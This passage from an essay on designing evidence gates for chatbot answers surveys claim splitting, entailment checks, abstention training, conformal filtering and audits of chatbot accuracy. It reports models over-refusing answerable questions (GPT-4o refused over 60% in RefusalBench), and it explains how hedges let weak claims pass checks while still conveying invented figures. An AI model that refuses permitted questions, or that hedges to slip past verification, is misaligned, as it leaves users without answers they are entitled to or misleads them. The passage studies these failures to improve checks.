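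A splitter can also do harm by correcting the text. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) altered a year in biographies of 176 well-known people and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split them. When the model was instructed to correct false facts, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the altered text in favour of what it had learned in training. Under other instructions, at most 0.5% did. A gate with such a splitter could approve the corrected year and then show the user the original text with the wrong year. To prevent this, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has its splitter copy claims word for word.

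The benefit of splitting is less clear. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, noted that it had improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged but multiplied the cost by two to four.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the benefit of splitting claims into parts depends on the evidence. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had the model Qwen3-14B judge whether each rumour was true or false. They scored its judgements from 0 to 1, giving both answers equal weight. Without splitting, the model scored 0.564. When people supplied the correct verdict on each part and picked out the relevant passages, the score rose to 0.627. When the model supplied the verdicts itself and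 every part came with the same set of articles, the score fell to 0.434. This is discouraging for gates, since most of them have nobody to pick out passages. But the scores measure only judgements of whole rumours, so they don't capture the benefit of a gate that can delete one bad part and keep the others.

Papers on conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping errors below a chosen rate, mostly take for granted a function that splits answers into claims. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, assume such a function and define a claim as an "atomic proposition", but decline to formalise where one ends and the next begins. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain "sub-claims" from an answer, and their proof works for any definition of a sub-claim.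 The missing definition doesn't break their guarantee, which covers the filtered answer as a whole, but it makes results hard to compare. For example, Rubin-Toles and colleagues report keeping at least 80% of the original claims, a percentage that depends on how finely the function splits the answer.

### Sentences that are not plain statements of fact

Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid debatable statements. A general assistant can't avoid them, so its designer has to decide what support each kind of sentence needs.

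Some opinions contain a factual claim. "Ibuprofen is the best painkiller for a sore back" needs evidence from trials once "best" is defined. "The tablets taste awful" is subjective, but a model has never tasted one and can properly report only what other people think. Calling a poem beautiful needs no evidence. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, they classed five as subjective, often because the system had copied someone's opinion as if it were fact. In such cases, the source would support a sentence that attributes the opinion to whoever held it.

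Moral judgements are harder because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true. A gate that required a source for each one might stop a model from writing that slavery was wrong. A more sensible gate would require the model to give its reasons and test the factual ones.

Nobody can yet check a prediction such as (d) against the outcome, but present evidence and the past record of the method behind it can still support it, as they do for a weather forecast.

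A hypothesis needs less support than an assertion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits scientific claims into conditions, such as who received a treatment and what effect it had, and marks some as critical. Its system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them, and otherwise reports that there is not enough information. A system that withholds unjustified claims could require full support for assertions but allow any hypothesis that the evidence doesn't contradict, provided the model labels it as a hypothesis.

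A summary should be checked against the text that the user supplied. If a user's letter contains the 23% figure, the summary should report that the letter gives 23%, even if the figure is wrong. A gate that checked the figure against medical sources would then delete an accurate report. Statements about existing fiction are likewise judged against the fiction. Wanner and colleagues point out that we can judge "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" to be true, though it is false in reality. If the model makes up a new story at the user's request, its sentences are not claims about the world and need no support.

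Metropolitansky and Larson classify recommendations as unverifiable. This does little harm with (e), but "Take ibuprofen every four hours with your lisinopril" is also a recommendation. It presupposes that doing so is safe for the person who asked, and a gate should test that claim.

Someone who asks for a function that sorts dates will take the code they receive as a claim that the function works, even though code itself is neither true nor false. Tests are the natural way to justify that claim, although they cover only the cases that somebody thought to run.

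Few people would want a citation for common knowledge such as (a), but whether a gate can exempt a claim depends on the question. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that it is usually reasonable to assume that √2 is irrational, but not when proving it. Similarly, if the user had asked whether ibuprofen reduces inflammation, (a) would be the answer and would need a source. A list of exempt facts would also have to exclude popular errors, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains.

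### Hedging

A model can make almost any claim pass a justification check by weakening the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto count a statement as correct if it follows from a trusted reference, so a vaguer statement is easier to get right. If the reference says Abraham Lincoln was born on a farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is also correct. Their method deliberately uses vaguer statements to make answers more likely to be correct, but this also makes the answers less useful.

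Hedges lower the requirement further. "This may happen in 23% of people who take both drugs" is hard to fault because nobody can rule it out, but the reader still comes away with the number. A gate that changes "does" to "may" when a claim fails can therefore introduce this problem. "Some say it happens in 23% of people" is true if even one forum post says so. A gate can prevent this by requiring a named source and also testing the attributed claim, at least when the user is likely to act on the claim.

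However, the gate can't ignore every "may" and "can". In (b), "can" means that ibuprofen has this effect in some cases. If the gate removed the word, it would test a stronger claim than the model made.

Defenders of hedging can reply that hedges can be tested in bulk. If "probably" stands for 70%, about 70% of the claims marked "probably" should turn out to be true. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence on arithmetic problems, and it remained moderately calibrated when the problems changed. Without special training, models can do much worse. GPT-4o, for example, was overconfident on science questions in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Both studies used explicit confidence levels, but words like "may" have no agreed probability, so someone would have to assign one before scoring them.

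A model can also be calibrated without being informative. Imagine 100 claims marked "probably", of which 70 are common knowledge and 30 are inventions. The calibration is perfect, but the hedge gives the reader no help in telling them apart. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), does penalise this:

$$0.7 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

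A model that assigned 100% to the true claims and 0% to the invented ones would get a perfect score of 0. A designer who wants to allow hedges should therefore score them this way rather than on calibration alone. Even a good score wouldn't show that the model had grounds for any particular claim.

### Misleading with true sentences

Every sentence in an answer can be justified while the answer as a whole misleads. Suppose the model replied that ibuprofen is available without a prescription, that millions of people take it, and that many of them have high blood pressure. These statements are all true, but together they suggest that ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

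Leaving something out can have the same effect. Ibuprofen taken with a drug like lisinopril can also harm the kidneys, especially in older people. The five-sentence answer mentions only blood pressure, so a reader might think checking it at home is enough. No test of (a) to (e) would catch this, because the problem is a missing sentence. Omissions can even raise scores on common measures. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a higher FActScore by stating fewer facts.

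The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without stating it. A gate could treat implicatures as claims by having a second model list what an ordinary reader would conclude from the answer, and then testing each conclusion. Finding the implicatures is the hard part. Akhter and colleagues describe an earlier collection of political claims, ClaimDecomp, that includes implied sub-claims, but its creators derived these from justifications that journalists had already written, which a gate would not have. A gate would also need a limit on how far to look, because almost any answer will suggest something false to somebody.

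## Can each claim be made to depend on a source?

Once software has split an answer into claims, it can look for a document that supports each one and block those for which it finds none. This is a mechanical form of evidentialism that counts only documents as evidence. Chatbots that search the web and show links already perform the first steps.

### How the gate works

The full procedure has five steps:

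1. A search program fetches documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input.
2. The model drafts an answer.
3. For each claim in the draft, software picks out the passages most likely to bear on it.
4. A second model estimates whether those passages entail the claim, which means that the claim must be true if they are.
5. The gate keeps the claim and cites the passage, rewrites the claim to match what the passage supports, or drops it.

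A model can find the right document without reading it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, that run their own searches and choose which results to open. Even when the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results, each model opened a decisive source in at most 46% of trials. When they put the decisive passage in the input, Qwen3.5 answered correctly 51 percentage points more often than with an uninformative passage, and Nemotron 22 points more often. A citation to a page listed in the search results may therefore point to something the model never read.

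For the entailment test, Abdaljalil and colleagues, whose system splits scientific claims into conditions, use a general-purpose model that compares one condition with one sentence at a time. If c is a condition and e₁, e₂ and so on are the sentences of evidence, it computes two scores:

$$s^{\text{ent}} = \max_j P(\text{entail} \mid c, e_j), \qquad s^{\text{con}} = \max_j P(\text{contradict} \mid c, e_j)$$

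If the contradiction score reaches its threshold, the condition counts as contradicted, however high the entailment score is. Otherwise, it counts as supported if the entailment score reaches its own threshold, and as missing if it doesn't. Contradiction takes priority because Abdaljalil and colleagues consider it worse to affirm an unsupported claim than to reject a supported one.

Comparing single sentences makes the test simple but can miss support that spans more than one sentence. If one sentence says that a group of drugs can weaken lisinopril and the next says that ibuprofen belongs to that group, neither sentence alone entails that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril.

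### The ibuprofen answer at the gate

Suppose the search again finds only the lisinopril leaflet, which warns that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect.

| Sentence | Closest passage | Test result | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Ibuprofen is a painkiller | None | Missing | Search again or drop |
| (b) It can weaken lisinopril | The warning | Supported | Keep and cite |
| (c) This happens in 23% of people | The warning, which gives no figure | Missing | Rewrite or drop |
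| (d) Your reading may be higher this week | The warning | Borderline | Depends on the threshold |
| (e) Ask a pharmacist | Not tested | None | Keep |

A second search would probably find the leaflet for ibuprofen itself, so the gate could keep (a). The gate could rewrite (c) as "This happens in some people", but it should then test the new sentence, because the model may introduce another error. Sentence (d) is harder to judge. Most readers would accept that it follows from the warning, but the leaflet doesn't mention this week or this user, and strict entailment software might mark the claim as missing. A lower threshold would let (d) through, along with weaker inferences. A designer can set the threshold statistically, but people have to label examples first.

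### The rule in formal terms

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built by DeepMind. The model answered questions and quoted a web page word for word as evidence. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80% of the remaining questions.

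Around the same time, researchers at Google proposed a standard for judging such answers. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with it when it is prefaced by "According to this source". By design, the test does not check whether the source is right.

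Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, turn the idea into a rule for a whole answer. Let q be a question, g its correct answer and C the documents supplied. The function s(C, g) equals 1 if the documents contain sufficient correct support for g, and 0 if they don't. The model should then respond as follows:

$$a^{*}(q,g,C) = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } s(C,g)=1 \\ \text{"Insufficient information."} & \text{if } s(C,g)=0 \end{cases}$$

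The rule requires the model to abstain when the documents lack the answer, even if it could answer correctly from its training. This is stricter than what we ask of people, who may state common knowledge without looking it up.

Li and colleagues allow a model to use its memory to interpret a document, but this exception is hard to limit. Suppose the leaflet warned only about "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs" and never named ibuprofen. A model that knows ibuprofen is one of them could derive (b), and most pharmacists would call that reading the leaflet correctly. But (b) would then depend on a remembered fact as well as the leaflet. A gate that forbids this would block useful answers, and one that permits it needs a way to decide how much the model may add.

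The rule also relies on the correct answer, g, which researchers know when they build a test but nobody knows when a user asks a real question. If the only document found supports a false answer, the rule requires the system to abstain, because the document does not support g. A gate that checks only the document would allow the false answer.

### Keeping a model to its documents

Li and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Qwen3-8B, could learn the rule. They prepared three versions of each training question. The first had documents that supported the answer, the second added misleading documents, and the third kept only the misleading ones. They then compared a model trained to answer the first two versions with one also trained to abstain on the third. The table shows averages across four collections of questions.

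| Method | Correct when support was present | Answered when support was absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Trained only to answer | 66.1% | 100% |
| Trained to answer and to abstain | 66.1% | 0% |

The instruction failed almost completely on one collection, which contained trivia questions. The model answered without support 99.6% of the time there. Li and colleagues point out that a model is most likely to have the answers to these questions in memory.

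The perfect score in the last row shows only that the trained model had learned to notice when support was absent, not to judge whether partial support was enough. When the researchers left one of the necessary documents in place and removed the rest, the model still answered 83.1% of the questions. Partial support is common in practice. For example, a leaflet that confirms an interaction but gives no percentage only partly supports a sentence that states both.

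A designer can also enforce the rule from outside the model. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain with a hard gate, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten questions were answerable, ten were unanswerable, ten had conflicting sources, ten came with related documents that lacked the answer, and ten pressed the model to sound confident. Each model answered every question under four conditions, for 600 trials.

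The gate combined three measures between 0 and 1. A was the agreement among three answers to the question, P was the similarity of the answers when the question was rephrased, and C was the share of the answer's content words found in the documents. The gate blocked an answer if

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

The table shows the share of all questions that the model answered when it should have abstained or, in a few cases with GPT-3.5-turbo, answered wrongly.

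| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate did worst with conflicting sources, where it let through seven of ten answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, using words that appeared in the documents. Hintsanen reports values of at least 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C in these cases. Even at those minimums, S is 0.54, just low enough to pass. An entailment test would also have let these answers through unless it looked for contradictions, because the chosen source entailed them.

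Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both safeguards, but the main experiment is weak evidence for this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for the two better models, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it prevented one error in 50 questions. The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withhold one answer they could have given.

A second test gives a better reason to use a gate. Hintsanen asked 100 questions with no documents at all, so that abstention was always correct, and the instructed GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate blocked all 100 answers. This result was nearly guaranteed, because C is 0 without documents and an answer then passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. But a mechanical rule is useful because it works the same way however poorly the model follows instructions. The gate required about 22 model calls per question.

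### Recognising that the evidence falls short

Documents can fail to support an answer in many ways, and models handle some of these better than others. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from the supplied documents and altered the questions or documents to create defects. Some versions contained contradictory figures. Others asked about a company division that didn't exist, or for a city's average income when the text gave only two salaries. They used 176 kinds of alteration, the mildest of which left the question answerable, to catch models that refuse too readily.

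The researchers tested more than 30 models, which had to either answer or give a code for the reason they couldn't. With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, Claude's score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. Letting Claude reason for longer before replying changed its score by less than one percentage point.

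These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. On the single-document questions, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it gave the right reason in just 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its refusals were often indiscriminate. The test items had flaws too, and an expert who checked a sample of the multi-document ones rejected about one in nine. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

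A gate can block an unsupported claim without identifying what is wrong with the evidence, but its next step should depend on the problem. It can search again if information is missing, or ask the user what they meant if the question is ambiguous. Neither would help if the documents contradict each other. Muhamed and colleagues found that models tended to classify the problem as missing information whatever the real defect was, so a system that relied on their diagnosis would often search again needlessly.

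*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether the evidence was sufficient before answering. A response earned 0.5 points for using the required format and another point for judging sufficiency correctly. If the evidence was sufficient, the model could earn more by quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. If it was insufficient, the model could still offer an answer from memory under a disclaimer, and the reward did not depend on whether that answer was correct.

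Training mainly changed which mistakes Qwen3-4B made on questions about scientific papers. The share of insufficient cases it recognised rose from 42.2% to 74.9%, but its score on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%, so overall accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 74.4%. The gain on a second collection was also small, from 77.8% to 81.2%, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure random variation.

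In the same study, DeepSeek's chat model recognised 76.0% of the insufficient cases in the second collection with an ordinary prompt. It recognised 1.0% with a more elaborate prompting method that assumes the documents contain the answer.

GRACE's disclaimers have the same weakness as other hedges. "The documents give no figure, but from memory it is about 23%" is more honest than (c) without a disclaimer, but it still gives the user an unsupported number. A strict gate would delete everything after "no figure".

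### Reading or remembering

A model may appear to answer from documents while repeating what it learned in training. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who runs Procter & Gamble and providing passages that describe the company's products but don't name its chief executive. The model may name one anyway. To test for this, the researchers replace the real names in the question and passages with invented ones, which the model can't have learned anything about, and ask again. If the answer comes from the passages, it should change to match the new names.

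The software makes three such copies. It translates each new answer back into the original names and calculates the share that match the original answer:

$$s(q,C) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_i^{-1}(\hat{y}_i) = \hat{y}\right]$$

Here ŷ is the original answer, ŷᵢ is the answer in copy i, and πᵢ⁻¹ restores the real names. The system answers only if the share is at least 0.60, so at least two of the three copies must agree.

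With GPT-5.1, the answers matched 80% of the time when a passage supported the original answer, but only 22% when it just mentioned the right names. On a collection of unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 70.1% of the time, and a rival method that scores whether the evidence is sufficient abstained 70.7% of the time. On a collection where most abstention was unwarranted, the rival method abstained on 49.6% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for Twin Worlds.

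Nguyen and colleagues also report a more dramatic result on 200 hard unanswerable questions. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for a method based on repeated answers and 11% for the evidence-scoring method. The gap is largely due to selection, because they chose questions that those two methods favoured answering. The best of the other methods they tried is a fairer comparison, and it abstained on 31%.

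The idea suits the ibuprofen answer, although the study replaced people, organisations, places and dates rather than drugs. If each drug had an invented name, the warning in the leaflet would still support (b). A remembered 23% would probably disappear, because the model would have learned nothing about the invented names. However, the method would be too strict if the leaflet mentioned only the group of drugs that ibuprofen belongs to. The model would no longer recognise the drug as a member of that group, so it could not make an inference that most people consider legitimate.

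Even when the documents stay the same, the conversation around them affects whether a model abstains. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models on-topic passages that did not contain the answer, then added the model's own earlier wrong answer to the conversation in different wordings. Compared with a conversation that had no earlier answer, a confident "The answer is..." from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

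The passages were the same each time, so these shifts can't reflect a change in the evidence. Part of the rise for gpt-oss may come from the request, because the researchers counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention. Still, the results support using a separate checker rather than a model's own judgement. A checker that receives only a claim and a passage is not exposed to pressure from an insistent user, though it can test only the claims that the model writes.

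### Audits of products that cite sources

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 questions. The tools search the companies' own collections of legal material. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Ask Practical Law AI, and about 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI also failed to give a full answer to over 60% of the questions, so hallucinations made up more than 40% of the answers it did give. The tests took place in 2024, so these rates don't describe the current products.

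AI search engines did badly at a simpler task. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight of them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that led to the article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer.

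In a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

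These figures show that a link beside a sentence is poor evidence that a person or program has checked the sentence against the source. They don't measure what a full gate could achieve, because the audits examined what reached the user and didn't establish whether any software had compared the claims with the sources.

### When the source is the problem

An entailment test compares two texts, so it can't detect an error that both contain. If the search finds a forum post claiming that the interaction affects 23% of people, (c) passes with a perfect score. GopherCite's developers encountered this problem in 2022 when they tested the system on questions that invite popular misconceptions, and concluded that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

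A source may also be out of date. In the legal audit, Lexis+ AI presented a test for abortion laws as current although the US Supreme Court had overruled the case that established it in 2022. In the broadcasters' audit, ChatGPT named Francis as the pope months after his death. Checking dates helps, but an old page is often still correct and a new one may copy outdated information.

A model may also have written the source. Suppose a health website publishes an article by a chatbot that invented the 23%, and two other sites copy it. A search then finds three pages that agree, and a gate that requires two supporting sources would approve the claim, although all three pages repeat the same invention. Additional sources add justification only if they are independent, and a page rarely shows where its author got a number.

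A claim can also overstate a good source that it cites. If a trial found the interaction only at high doses, citing it for (b) would leave out the condition under which the finding holds. A careful entailment test should reject the claim, but a test for shared words, like the one in Hintsanen's gate, would not.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when sources conflict. In Hintsanen's experiment and in RefusalBench, the right response to contradictory documents is to abstain. Li and colleagues train their model to give the correct answer despite the conflict, because they don't consider disagreement alone a reason to refuse. Evidentialism supports abstaining when the evidence is evenly balanced and answering when one side is stronger, as when a regulator's leaflet contradicts an anonymous post. A gate therefore has to take into account the quality of sources as well as their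 content, and an entailment score doesn't measure quality.

A system can avoid weighing the evidence by leaving that to the reader. Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that legal AI systems show evidence for and against each claim from trustworthy sources, so that the user can accept or reject it. This works best for people who can judge the evidence, such as the lawyers Wehnert had in mind. Someone with a sore back who sees one document that says ibuprofen is fine and another that warns against it has little basis for choosing between them.

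### Would a list of approved sources solve this?

The gate could instead accept only documents from a list of approved sources. For the ibuprofen question, these might be leaflets that a medicines regulator has approved. The search would then exclude the forum post and the chatbot's article, and the gate would pass (a) and (b) and block (c). For a narrow subject with a competent authority, this works much better than searching the open web.

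Restricting a system to approved sources doesn't remove the need for the other checks. The legal research tools already searched collections selected by their publishers, and they still produced false statements and citations that did not support their claims. An approved source can also be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization declared that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A gate that accepted claims only from official health bodies would have blocked those of the scientists who were right at the time.

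Wehnert concedes that it is not always easy to determine which sources to trust. A regulator is a good authority on drug interactions but not on whether a local pharmacy is open, so the list of trusted sources has to vary with the subject. Two regulators may also give different advice, and someone then has to rank them or accept that the system will withhold an answer.

The list also excludes a lot of sound evidence. It omits new research until an approved body has reviewed it, side effects that patients have noticed but no regulator has recorded, and much local knowledge. Users who write in a language with few official publications would get fewer answers. If a careful trial published last month measured how many people are affected by taking both drugs, a gate limited to leaflets would reject the best available evidence on the point where (c) needs it.

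A designer can recover some of this by allowing unlisted sources if the answer describes them. The model might write that a recent trial, which no regulator has yet reviewed, reports a certain percentage. The gate would then have to check the description as well as the number. It would also need a threshold for how obscure or unreliable a source can be before citing it, even with an accurate description, does more harm than withholding the claim.

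## Can the model's confidence decide what it may say?

When no document confirms or refutes a claim, a gate can use the model's confidence instead. It passes claims to which the model assigns a high probability and withholds the rest. This is close to reliabilism, because high confidence can justify a claim only if confident claims of that kind are usually true.

### Where a confidence score comes from

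A model already computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest score is the product of those probabilities over the whole claim:

$$P(\text{claim}) = \prod_{k} P(\text{token}_k \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

The probability a model assigns to a sentence measures how likely it was to write those exact words, not how likely the claim is to be true. A sentence of twelve tokens at 90% each has a probability of only 28%, and the model splits probability among the different ways of wording the same claim. Designers therefore often ask the model a second question, such as whether the claim is true, and use the probability of the token "yes".

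A designer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even with chatbots whose operators don't share token probabilities, but the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text.

Another option is a probe, a program that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a claim and estimates whether the claim is true. Developers train it on claims that people have labelled, so it may do badly on unfamiliar subjects. The trivia selector that Terven and colleagues trained had this problem on a second set of questions. Some designers instead count how often a claim recurs when the model answers the same question several times.

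### How well calibrated are current models?

Training a model to be a chatbot can damage its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but much less well after the later stages. When models state their confidence as a percentage, the figure tends to be too high, as GPT-4o's was on science questions in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

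Much of the evidence on newer chatbots comes from audits of their ordinary answers, which convey confidence through tone rather than a percentage. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some answers presented old figures as current, or applied a rule from one part of the UK to all four nations.

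TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish broadcaster's account of the findings, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini miscounted the migrants who arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, because it subtracted July's arrivals from a total that also included 1 August. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that the chatbots give correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

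DeepSeek's mistake also shows a limit of any score that depends on a model's memory. If the training text ended before July, high confidence in the answer "Starmer" was reasonable given that text, and a confidence gate would have allowed it. A search for the current prime minister would have been a better check.

Other audits in 2026 had similar results. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, with more than 22,000 prompts. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, attempted every question and rarely admitted that they didn't know something. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. It found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were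 also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so that finding needs independent confirmation.

Measuring calibration requires a probability for each answer, and an answer's tone doesn't provide one. Still, the audits give users good reason not to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

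### Setting the threshold from labelled answers

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if claims with higher scores are more often true. If a model is right only 75% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the designer can discover this from labelled examples and raise the threshold to compensate. Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses that include the right one at a chosen rate. A set of possible paragraphs would be useless. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by treating an answer as the set of more specific statements that entail it. Deleting a claim makes the answer less specific and so more likely to be correct.

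The designer starts with n calibration questions similar to those that users will ask. The model answers them, software splits the answers into claims and scores each claim, and people mark the claims true or false. For calibration answer i, the lowest safe threshold is

$$r_i = \inf\{t : \text{every claim in answer } i \text{ that scores above } t \text{ is true}\}$$

In practice, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If the answer contains no false claims, any threshold is safe and r takes the lowest possible value. The designer then chooses α, the acceptable share of answers with an error, and sorts the n thresholds from smallest to largest. The gate's threshold is the one in position

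$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a designer has nine calibration answers about common drugs, with scores that run from 0 to 1, and accepts an error in one answer out of five. These are the lowest safe thresholds in order:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
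| Lowest safe threshold | 0 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With n = 9 and α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.71. The gate deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or less. With invented scores for the ibuprofen answer, it would do the following:

| Sentence | Score | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Ibuprofen is a painkiller | 0.98 | Keep |
| (b) It can weaken lisinopril | 0.91 | Keep |
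| (c) This happens in 23% of people | 0.55 | Delete |
| (d) Your reading may be higher this week | 0.68 | Delete |
| (e) Ask a pharmacist | None | Keep |

The gate removes the invented percentage, but it also removes the sound conclusion in (d). If the 23% figure had appeared often in the model's training text and the model had scored (c) at 0.80, the gate would have kept that false claim and still removed (d).

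### Why the guarantee holds

The proof makes no assumption about how the model works. If someone also labeled the new answer and found its lowest safe threshold, there would be ten thresholds in all. If the ten questions come from the same source in random order, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In those cases it is below 0.71, so every claim in the new answer that scores above 0.71 is true.

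The general result is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

If no two thresholds are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the gate is not much stricter than necessary. The guarantee depends on the random-order condition, which is called exchangeability.

Nine examples are too few for some targets. For a 90% target, the designer would use the ninth-smallest threshold, 0.88. A 95% target would require the tenth-smallest, but there are only nine, so the gate could meet the target only by withholding everything. The designer would need at least 19 labelled answers to set a threshold for that target.

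The proof doesn't require the scores to be informative either, so the guarantee covers even the random numbers that Mohri and Hashimoto included among the scores they tried. With random scores, false claims rank high as often as true ones, so the threshold rises until little of the answer is left. Good scores let the gate keep more of the answer at the same promised error rate.

### The results with GPT-4

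Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter in 2024 on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Their main score counted how many times a claim reappeared in five further answers and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

Only 25% to 30% of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. The gain was similar on mathematics problems, where it removed only about 10%. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one that makes fewer errors should need fewer claims removed to reach the same accuracy.

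They checked the guarantee by splitting each collection in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average error rate was very close to the target, but individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because each half contained only 25 questions. A company that labels one small set and sets its threshold once may therefore get an error rate several points above or below its target.

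### An average over similar questions

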